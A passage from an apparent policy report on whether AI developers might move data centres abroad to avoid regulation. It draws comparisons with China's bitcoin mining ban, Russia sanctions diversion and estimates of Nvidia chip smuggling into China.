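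The model relies mostly on public data, and its revenue figures are much less certain than its cost figures. It assumes the same revenue in every country, so it leaves out any customers a developer might lose by moving to escape oversight. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the data centre. If a fall has a similar effect, losing 5% of revenue because buyers distrusted the new location would reduce that value by more than a year's delay would.

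The model does not include AI safety rules, but its estimate of the cost of delay can be used as N in the earlier test of whether a move pays. By that estimate, delaying a 100 MW project by a year costs $550 million, or about $1.5 million a day. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If a developer moved such a project abroad to avoid one maximum penalty, a delay of 16 hours would cancel the saving. Avoiding a hundred such penalties would offset a delay of about 66 days.

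A developer that obeys the law pays for staff and tests instead of fines. Suppose this costs $20 million a year, the figure in the earlier AI Act example. Over twelve years, at the same 6% discount rate, that comes to about $168 million, slightly less than the cost of a three-month delay. The developer would save none of this by moving its chips, since SB 53 would still apply.

The result would change if the United States required a licence for every large AI data centre and took a year to issue it, because a typical project would then open after 36 months instead of 24. On Carnegie's figures, the UAE, Finland, Canada and India would all become better places to build, provided the developer could get chips and serve its customers there, but Germany would still be slower. A ban would push developers abroad much more strongly, because it would eliminate the full $10 billion value of a data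 centre at home. An otherwise identical data centre abroad would still be worth about $7.5 billion in today's money if it opened five years later.

A developer loses less money waiting for a licence to release a model than waiting for a licence to open a data centre, because its chips can do other work in the meantime. A ban gives developers a reason to build elsewhere only if it applies within the country's territory, rather than to the company wherever it operates.

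Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and several states are considering their own, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Local opponents object mainly to the centres' use of electricity and water, their effect on power prices and the small number of permanent jobs they create. A developer that one county turns away can usually go to another state, so these bans would have to become much more widespread before they pushed large amounts of computing abroad.

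### Researchers and their home governments

Researchers do not have to live near the chips they use. The policy researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build anywhere and "access resources remotely." He was discussing export controls, but the same is true of a lab that wants lighter safety rules. It can train in Malaysia while its staff stay in San Francisco. The lab needs to move its staff only if it also wants to escape its home government's authority over the company.

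Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens. Those on employer-sponsored visas could lose their progress towards permanent residence if they left. They would also need permission to work in the new country, and their partners may not be allowed to work there. Building a large model takes a team with a lot of unwritten practical knowledge, so a researcher who moves alone becomes less productive, as does a lab that leaves half its team behind. Competitors in the same city would gladly hire those who stayed. These obstacles are hard to quantify, but they give a lab good reason to move its computing before its people.

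Governments can also restrict what their citizens do for foreign companies. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence to support certain advanced chip production in China. This export control applies to making chips, not to training models.

China goes further and restricts travel itself. Since the beginning of 2026 its authorities have limited foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Under separate rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can stop people from leaving if they suspect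 them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that threatens industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or emigrate. If so, the restrictions could lead some of them to emigrate.

Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after the sale of Manus, a company that had already left China. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. That summer the company laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had annual recurring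 revenue of $100 million, and Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). On 27 April the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026) reported. Meta cut its ties with Manus in June. A group including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, Chinese investors in Manus before the sale, bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus became independent again under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Singapore said the affair had not broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns, Caixin also reported.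 Manus evidently could not count on Singapore, where it had moved, to resist the order.

On 8 October the parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million from investors that again included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. It has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing, but the listing process will not begin before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). It is also building a product team in China, and all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the announcement are in Beijing.

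Manus needed only a few months to move its legal seat and part of its team, but fifteen months later it was hiring in Beijing again. China had no formal power over Manus as a Singapore company. China's order probably worked because the founders and several of the main investors still had strong ties to the country, and because Meta had little to gain from defying it. The case concerned foreign investment and control over technology, not AI safety, and Manus is far smaller than a frontier lab. But a government could use similar personal and financial ties to enforce a safety rule against a company that had moved away.

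### The Gulf and Johor

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres there. The best-known project is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners intend to use 1 GW for a site called Stargate UAE. At full size the campus would draw about four times as much power as Colossus 2 does now.

Brookings names cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build and government investment funds as the region's attractions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and that providers there can serve customers in Europe, Africa and the rest of the Middle East. The Gulf states also have their own reasons for wanting the projects, including a source of income after oil and more influence abroad.

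The stated reasons for moving to the Gulf include light regulation of construction and energy. Neither Brookings nor Phillips-Robins and colleagues list weaker oversight of AI models among the attractions, but companies would be unlikely to advertise that motive, so its absence proves little. The timing is better evidence against it. When the agreements were announced, the United States had no federal AI safety rule based on compute, and SB 53 was not yet law. American developers had almost no rules of that kind to escape at home, and moving to the Gulf would not free them from their duties under EU law.

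Moving to the Gulf may bring more supervision. Brookings points out that a host government can compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that it gains leverage as more American infrastructure is tied to its territory. The United States also keeps some control through the conditions it attaches to chip exports. Data centres in the Gulf face more physical danger than those in the United States. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and one estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at 19 times its earlier level. Electricity supply may also limit how much computing the region can host. The Gulf countries together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the US total.

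Johor's growth has more to do with Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait and largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their demand for electricity and land. Johor had cheaper land and available power, and was close enough to serve the same customers. This is a rare case in which a near-ban probably helped push computing across a border, although it restricted new data centres rather than the work done in them. American companies later joined in, and by July 2025 Oracle and others were "massively expanding" their data centres in Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

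Weaker AI safety oversight is not among the usual explanations for Johor's data centres either, but part of the demand for computing there probably does come from arbitrage around export controls. The Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia have few alternatives. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* listed Johor among the large AI clusters that the Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, might have hurt.

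## What happened when cryptocurrency mining was banned

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 is the closest thing to a real trial of a ban on large data centres. China had almost half of the world's bitcoin mining at the time. Miners switched off their machines within weeks. Many shipped them abroad, and others carried on in secret.

### Why miners can work almost anywhere

Bitcoin relies on people called miners, rather than a bank, to keep its accounts. Miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions, or block, to a shared ledger. A mining machine combines the block with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed formula and repeats this with new numbers until the output starts with enough zeros. The first miner to find a number that works earns new bitcoin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*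 (2026), and the difficulty adjusts so that this happens about every ten minutes. Since 2013 miners have used chips designed for this one task. Each guess is independent, so the machines don't need to share results with each other. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards, so even a few dozen machines can earn a steady income. The machines need electricity, cooling and an ordinary internet connection.

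Chinese miners were used to moving before the ban. Many spent the dry season in Xinjiang, which has cheap coal power, and took their machines to Sichuan when the rains made hydropower cheaper. Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 wet season.

### Where the miners went

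The main record of the miners' move is a map by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It shows each country's estimated share of the hashrate, the total number of guesses miners make per second.

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

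The published map ends in January 2022, only seven months after the ban, so it has no one-year figure. China's share had been falling well before June 2021, so part of the later shift would probably have happened without the ban.

The ban still had a large and sudden effect. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that global hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. This is one of the firmer figures, because researchers can calculate total hashrate from how quickly miners find blocks, without knowing where the miners are. Hashrate had almost fully recovered by late December and set a new record in February 2022, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). New machines account for some of the recovery, so the rebound doesn't prove that every displaced miner found a new site.

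The country shares are much less certain. Miners connect to their pool over the internet, and their IP addresses usually indicate which country they are in. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools add up their miners' hashrate by country and send the researchers only the totals. These pools covered between 32% and 38% of the network, and the researchers assumed that the rest had the same distribution. A miner who connects through a server in another country is counted in that country. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together had 9% of the world's mining on the map, although the researchers knew of little or no real mining in either.

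This weakness mattered most just after the ban. China's measured share went from zero in August to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it unlikely that mining really recovered that much within a month, because miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites. It thinks many miners had kept operating and hidden their location until they felt safer.

The centre's own numbers also suggest that some of the mining the map placed abroad in August was probably in China all along. Its shares imply that global hashrate rose by about 16 exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second between August and September, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30, so the reported total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14. The US share fell from 35.4% to 27.7% (the second figure is from the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin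 mining operations despite ban last year*).

Later estimates disagree widely. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cites figures from Hashrate Index, a tracking service, that put China back in third place with 14% of global mining at the end of October 2025. The same service put the US share at about 38%. But a 2024 survey cited by the Congressional Research Service put the US share at 75.4%, with China outside the top five. That survey covered about 48% of the network and relied on miners to respond, and miners breaking Chinese law have good reason not to.

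Sales of mining machines are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on miners being honest about where they are. The mining-machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Some of the buyers may have shipped their machines elsewhere.

### How host countries responded

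Kazakhstan took in many miners after the Chinese ban, and its hashrate peaked four months later, in October 2021. Repeated power cuts followed at the end of the year, and in January 2022 a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners. By January 2022, Kazakhstan's hashrate was 9% below its peak, and its share of the world total had fallen faster because other countries' hashrate was still growing. Its share was 2.6% in the 2024 survey.

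Miners who went abroad often misjudged the countries they moved to. FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026) collects accounts from speakers at an industry conference in Hong Kong. They said that the electricity prices miners had agreed in Kazakhstan changed overnight under new policies. In Ethiopia, they said, electricity was at one point available for only about 23% of each day, and miners could not get their machines out of the country. These anecdotes come from people who stayed in the business, so they may understate the losses. They fit the earlier observation that light regulation may not last as long as the investment it attracts.

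Iran had its own miners, attracted by subsidised electricity. The government licensed some, but temporarily banned mining in May 2021, during blackouts. The country then had 50 licensed centres using 209 megawatts (MW), and about 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* reports that authorities had already closed 1,620 illegal farms that together used 250 MW.

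The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained 1 bn of Malaysian power ministry* explains that Malaysia allows mining if the operator registers and meets environmental and energy-efficiency requirements. The country's campaign is against miners who steal electricity. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found 13,827 premises stealing electricity and put its losses at RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion, or $80,000 per site), according to a ministry reply to parliament reported by Malay Mail (2025). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police and the utility seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and made 629 arrests between 2022 and May 2026.

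### How utilities found illegal miners, and how many they missed

A miner who bypasses the meter leaves a gap between the electricity a utility sends down a line and the electricity it bills for. The Malaysian utility TNB monitors smart meters to find such gaps, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). TNB also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, which should help it notice when the same people rent somewhere new.

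Iran has relied more on tips. In 2021 it used informants to find machines in places from homes to mosques. The state grid company, Tavanir, later offered the public rewards of up to 200 million tomans, or about $2,300, for reports, according to CryptoNewz's *Crypto Mining Blamed for Up to 20% of Iran’s Power Imbalance*. Metering alone helps less there because many illegal miners pay for their power. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* reports that they pose as factories to get a cheaper tariff. Factories normally use a lot of electricity, so high consumption alone does not expose these miners.

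The official figures don't include the share of illegal mining that inspectors missed, but those for Iran allow a rough estimate. If licensed centres accounted for 15% of the electricity miners used in 2021, unlicensed miners were drawing almost 1,200 MW. The 250 MW that inspectors had closed by January 2021 would be about a sixth of all illegal mining up to then, even if none of those farms had reopened.

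More recent figures look worse for the inspectors. According to WANA, the head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor said that Iran had about 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 MW. ForkLog reported that more than 95% of them were unlicensed. The campaign had found 104 farms with 1,465 machines in Tehran Province, which has about a sixth of Iran's population. Even if the province had only a sixtieth of the country's unlicensed machines, inspectors would have found little more than a fifth of those in the province.

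Iran's government does not seem to know how much illegal mining there is. When an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel cut miners off from their pools in 2025, national electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW. Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down, according to Iran International. That is over twice the Tehran official's count. The real number is probably lower than Tavanir's, since a war also reduces demand by closing shops and offices. But the fall in demand reflects all miners, including those no inspector had visited.

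Malaysia has not published an estimate of total illegal mining to compare with the amount it has discovered. TNB's count of premises is more than four times the number of raids, although the periods differ and one raid can cover several buildings. For instance, police in Johor seized 71 machines from four premises in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). Even so, TNB has probably found sites faster than police could raid them.

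### The US count of mining sites

The United States became the largest host of bitcoin mining without knowing how many sites it had. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, tried to count them for *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Its staff found 137 sites by searching trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and the internet, and by using mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress.

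EIA could establish the maximum power demand of 101 of these sites, which totaled 10,275 MW, or 2.3% of average US electricity demand. This is an upper limit for those 101 sites, because sites often run below capacity, and it excludes the other 36. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites.

The agency then checked its count against an estimate that did not depend on finding individual sites. It took Cambridge's figure for the electricity that bitcoin mining uses worldwide and assumed that 38% of it was used in the United States, which gave a range of 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The 101 sites would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80% of capacity. That is within the range, but the range is so wide that EIA could have missed many sites and its total would still have been within it. The 38% also came from the January 2022 map, so it is subject to the same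 problems with location.

Electricity records played a smaller part. They confirmed mining at sites EIA already knew about from press articles and company reports, but did not uncover new ones. At five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021 and the plants themselves used a larger share of it, as one would expect when miners set up next to a generator. EIA planned to fill the gaps with a mandatory survey, but soon discontinued it.

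The 101 sites had an average capacity of 102 MW, about the size of a data centre that could exceed California's compute threshold in a month. EIA could find them through desk research because most large miners were operating legally, and many published their plans for investors. An AI company that publicly raises money would be about as easy to find. The count is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an undeclared data centre.

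### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | Training a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | From a dozen machines to 500 MW | Usually tens of megawatts or more |
| Interruption | Costs the income of the lost hours | Leaves much more expensive chips idle |
| Links between machines | None needed | Very fast links |
| Chip suppliers | Few, with no comparable export controls | Few, with strict export controls |
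| Resale | Only to other miners | To many kinds of buyer, where export law allows |
| Skilled staff | A few technicians | Technicians on site, researchers anywhere |

Size makes the biggest difference to detection. Malaysian raids found an average of 25 machines each. The Iranian figures imply about 3 kilowatts per machine, so a site of that size would draw about 75 kilowatts. The same power would run about 75 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need more than ten years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A 100 MW AI data centre draws as much power as 1,300 of these mining sites, all in one place. The Iranian inspectors' poor record against small farms therefore doesn't show how many large AI data centres a government would miss.

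Miners can use such small sites because their machines, unlike chips in AI training, don't have to exchange results at every step. This difference is shrinking because some training methods let chips exchange results less often, and researchers have used them to train smaller models over ordinary internet links. If these methods work as well for the largest models, a developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Using a finished model already takes far fewer chips in one place than training it.

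Miners can also cope with less reliable power than AI developers can. In Texas, miners earn money by switching off when the grid is short of power. An AI developer can save copies of a half-trained model and resume after a power cut, but its chips are so expensive that it can't afford to leave them idle often. At the earlier estimate of $1.5 million for each day's delay to a 100 MW site, Ethiopia's 23% supply would be ruinous. AI developers that want to move therefore have fewer countries to choose from than miners had.

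A few companies make most mining machines, just as Nvidia designs most AI chips. But Canaan could sell its machines without the kind of licence that Nvidia needs to sell to restricted destinations, and it kept selling in China after the ban. Having few suppliers helps a government only if the law makes them refuse some customers or report who their customers are.

A mining chip can only be used for mining, so an owner who leaves the business has to find another miner to buy it. AI chips are useful to thousands of companies, so they are easier to sell or rent out. However, US export law still applies to a restricted AI chip after resale, while used mining machines carry no comparable conditions.

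Staffing has little effect on where mining or AI hardware goes. The Johor operation had a manager and two technicians. AI data centres need more people on site, but they don't need the researchers there. Those researchers help to keep an AI developer within reach of its home government, a tie that miners don't have.

China's miners faced the loss of their whole business, so they were more like a company that export controls bar from buying AI chips than a lab that would have to file a safety report. Their exodus is evidence of what owners of computing hardware will do to avoid shutting down. It doesn't suggest that testing or disclosure rules would have a similar effect.

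AI development would also take longer to relocate than mining did. Global mining recovered in six months because miners could put machines in containers and plug them in wherever there was spare power. A large AI data centre takes about two years to build even in the fastest countries, so governments would have much more warning.

The map relied on what miners' connections revealed about their location, and it failed when miners had the strongest reason to mislead. Any AI monitoring system that relies on developers' own reports could fail in the same way just after a strict new rule takes effect. Estimates that didn't depend on miners' cooperation, such as those of total hashrate, machine sales and the fall in Iran's electricity demand, were more reliable, but none of them shows where a particular site is.

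Large mining companies are now converting their sites for AI. Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed AI data-centre deals worth billions of dollars, and Hut 8's contracts alone total $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). These companies already have large grid connections, so their buildings need only new chips, networks and cooling. A list of all large electricity users would already include a converted site that a list of AI data centres would miss until its owner declared the change.

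## Goods routed through third countries: Russia sanctions and AI chips

Unlike the makers of mining machines, Nvidia needs a US licence to sell its best products in China, so Chinese buyers without access to licensed chips have had to use intermediaries. Moving goods to a country or user other than the one declared is called diversion. The cases below involve breaches of export controls or sanctions, not AI safety rules, and a lab avoiding a safety rule can usually buy its chips openly. But the records that expose diverted chips also indicate how well a regulator could trace any large amount of compute that someone did not want to report.

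### Comparing two countries' trade records

A legal shipment between two countries should appear in the statistics twice, as an export in one and an import in the other. Economists call these paired records mirror trade statistics, and compare them to find gaps. Suppose Germany records $100 million of computer exports to Kyrgyzstan in a year, and Kyrgyzstan records $40 million of computer imports from Germany. On paper, computers worth $60 million left Germany and never arrived. The opposite gap also occurs, when the importing country records goods that the exporting country didn't record as leaving for that destination.

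Most such gaps have ordinary causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, so imports tend to look several per cent larger. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and customs officers in two countries may file the same machine under different product codes. Routing goods through a third country distorts the figures more. Exporters report the last destination they know of, while importers normally report the country where the goods were made. If a Hong Kong trader buys a server assembled in Malaysia and sells it to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China may record an import from Malaysia, even though both declarations are accurate.

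A gap is therefore better evidence of diversion if it is large, appears soon after a new restriction and is concentrated in the restricted goods.

### Russia after 2022

The sanctions on Russia gave economists a good opportunity to look for such patterns, because the EU, the United States and their allies restricted thousands of products within a few months. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, used monthly export data by detailed product category. Direct EU exports to Russia dropped sharply after March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose.

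Some of that rise could be innocent. Many Russians moved to these countries after the invasion and brought money with them, and local shops may have replaced Russian wholesalers with European ones. Brookings judged the boom far too large for domestic demand to explain, but conceded that the evidence was circumstantial. Product-level data help separate the two explanations, because newcomers with money would buy more of many things, while diversion should raise exports of sanctioned goods most. This test can mislead if exporters mislabel shipments. Javorcik (2023) suspected that some were doing so, and pointed to growing trade with the region in goods that resemble sanctioned ones, such as pumps and compressors.

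In a later version of the paper, Chupilkin and colleagues used mirror statistics to identify a second flow. Some goods that exporters sent through Russia to its neighbours appear in the exporting country's records but not in those of the declared destination. These goods never arrived, so an investigator who looked only for unusual growth in the imports of countries such as Kazakhstan or Armenia would miss them.

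The sanctions still reduced trade, and most of the lost trade did not return through the neighbours. In February 2023 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where all three of the paper's authors worked, considered the scale of possible evasion limited, according to Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*. But a country at war may care more about a few million dollars' worth of microchips than about a billion dollars' worth of cars.

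The sanctioning governments responded by focusing on a Common High Priority List of 50 customs codes for items that Russia needs for its weapons, with integrated circuits in the top tier. The list helps exporters, customs officers and banks identify orders that need closer checks. Even so, exports of some listed goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025, according to a report covered by IntelliNews. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from either country into Russia with little inspection.

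The United States also put pressure on banks. An executive order of 22 December 2023 allowed the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks are harder for a trader to replace than freight companies, because few will risk their access to dollars for one customer. Chinese banks began to refuse or delay payments from Russia, and some transfers took weeks or months. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since mid-2022. Russia's central bank reported that total imports fell by 8% in the second quarter, partly because of payment problems, which it said had also made supply chains longer and more expensive.

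The timing suggests that the threat to banks caused much of this, although Chinese exports had grown unusually fast in 2023 and might have slowed anyway. Traders later found other ways to pay, and trade partly recovered.

The effect on prices has lasted longer. Economists at the Bank of Finland compared the prices Chinese exporters charged Russian and other buyers for export-controlled goods. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others. Relative to other buyers, RussRussian buyers therefore faced a price increase of about 72% (1.87/1.09), and a fixed budget bought about 42% less. Part of the difference may reflect a shift towards more expensive models within the same product category.

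Most of the trade figures are in dollars, so higher prices can offset a fall in quantity. If the dollar value of Russia's recorded imports of a controlled good stayed level while its price rose by that much, the quantity it received would have fallen by two-fifths. A control that appears to have failed in the value statistics may still have kept out a good deal of equipment.

### How many AI chips reached China

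AI chip smuggling is harder to estimate because restricted AI chips have no customs code of their own. Servers containing an Nvidia H100 share a category with servers that any country may buy, so researchers have mostly worked from court cases, journalism and interviews with sellers.

CNAS (2025) published an influential early estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its model extrapolated from known cases, multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year. The number of sellers has some support, since Wall Street Journal reporters identified more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Sales per seller are much less certain, plausibly ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each,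 which gives 120,000 chips, close to the published figure. The upper end of the range depends heavily on a few very large sellers.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended this work to the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, often lawfully.

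Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it listed every case from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing. The cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, involving Supermicro servers and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000. Epoch AI then discounted cases where the chips might not have reached China, subtracted roughly a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered smuggling.

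The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to have discovered. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. In a rough version of the calculation, the midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after the discount for bad reporting. The total would then be about 190,000 if investigators had discovered 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had discovered 25%, and 1.5 million if they had discovered 10%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

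The second calculation follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, then adds chips that bypass the grey market. It gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The two ranges overlap a great deal, which is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The known cases alone don't justify that much confidence, since the 90% range based on them starts at 180,000.

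For *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, searched purchasing contracts published by Chinese universities and research institutes. In contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, it found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

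At $25,000 for an H100, the shipments would amount to about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate. But C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, and most documents don't name any. Private AI companies, which need far more chips than universities do, don't have to publish their contracts. The finds are good evidence that restricted chips reach specific institutions, including some on US blacklists, but they can't reliably show how many chips do.

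### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

In September 2026 Epoch AI applied mirror statistics to chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI described the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

This gap is the reverse of the one in Russia's case, where goods were recorded leaving Europe and then disappeared from the record. Here, China's figures show goods arriving from Malaysia that Malaysia's figures don't show leaving for China. Chinese law probably explains the difference. Selling US-restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to do so.

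Freight costs cannot explain a sixfold difference, and shipping delays could explain little of it over two years. Three other explanations are more plausible. Servers assembled in Malaysia and lawfully sold through Hong Kong or Singapore could appear in China's records as imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as exports to China. The two customs services may also classify servers and their parts differently. Finally, the Chinese figure covers all servers, some of which may have held ordinary processors or the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a special licence until April 2025.

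Researchers could test the first explanation by adding Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and seeing how much of the gap remained, and the second by comparing neighbouring product codes. A seizure in June 2026 suggests that false descriptions account for at least some of the gap. Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped 72 servers with AI chips worth $13 million, declared as computer components for re-export to another Asian country, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The consignment was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments that C4ADS found together.

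Malaysia's imports are consistent with either local use or re-export. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Johor was building data centres fast enough to use many of them. To tell how many stayed, an investigator would have to compare the chips that entered Malaysia with the chips running there.

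If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 130,000 H100-equivalents at H100 prices, or about 180,000 at the prices in the Supermicro case, where half the chips were newer and provided more computing power per dollar. Shipments through this one transit country would then account for a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

| Source | Period | Basis | Result | 90% range |
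|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Sellers multiplied by sales | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | CNAS figure carried forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Known cases scaled up; sellers multiplied by sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Chinese imports minus Malaysian exports | $3.2 billion of servers | Not applicable |
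| C4ADS | 2023–25 | Shipments that name restricted chips | $13.4 million | Not applicable |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Contracts that name restricted chips | 56 chips | Not applicable |

The first three estimates are closer than they seem. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates about 169,000 chips, not far above the CNAS figure. Epoch's total is larger because it includes 2025, when Epoch thinks smugglers moved 280,000 chips, and because it is measured in H100-equivalents. About half the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so those 280,000 chips had the computing power of 480,000 H100s.

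The three estimates also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from the same source. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. The Malaysian comparison is the most independent check so far, and it supports smuggling on the scale of billions of dollars, but it can't distinguish 300,000 H100-equivalents from a million.

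### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia within about two years. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of equipment containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's data centres. The difference of about 50,000 chips is the basis for the claim that Megaspeed diverted hardware to China.

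Tom's Hardware reported that US officials had noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold. Checking this takes only simple arithmetic. At the earlier H100 figure of one kilowatt per chip, 136,000 chips would need 136 MW, and Blackwell chips draw more. A company that has bought that many should be able to identify buildings with that much power.

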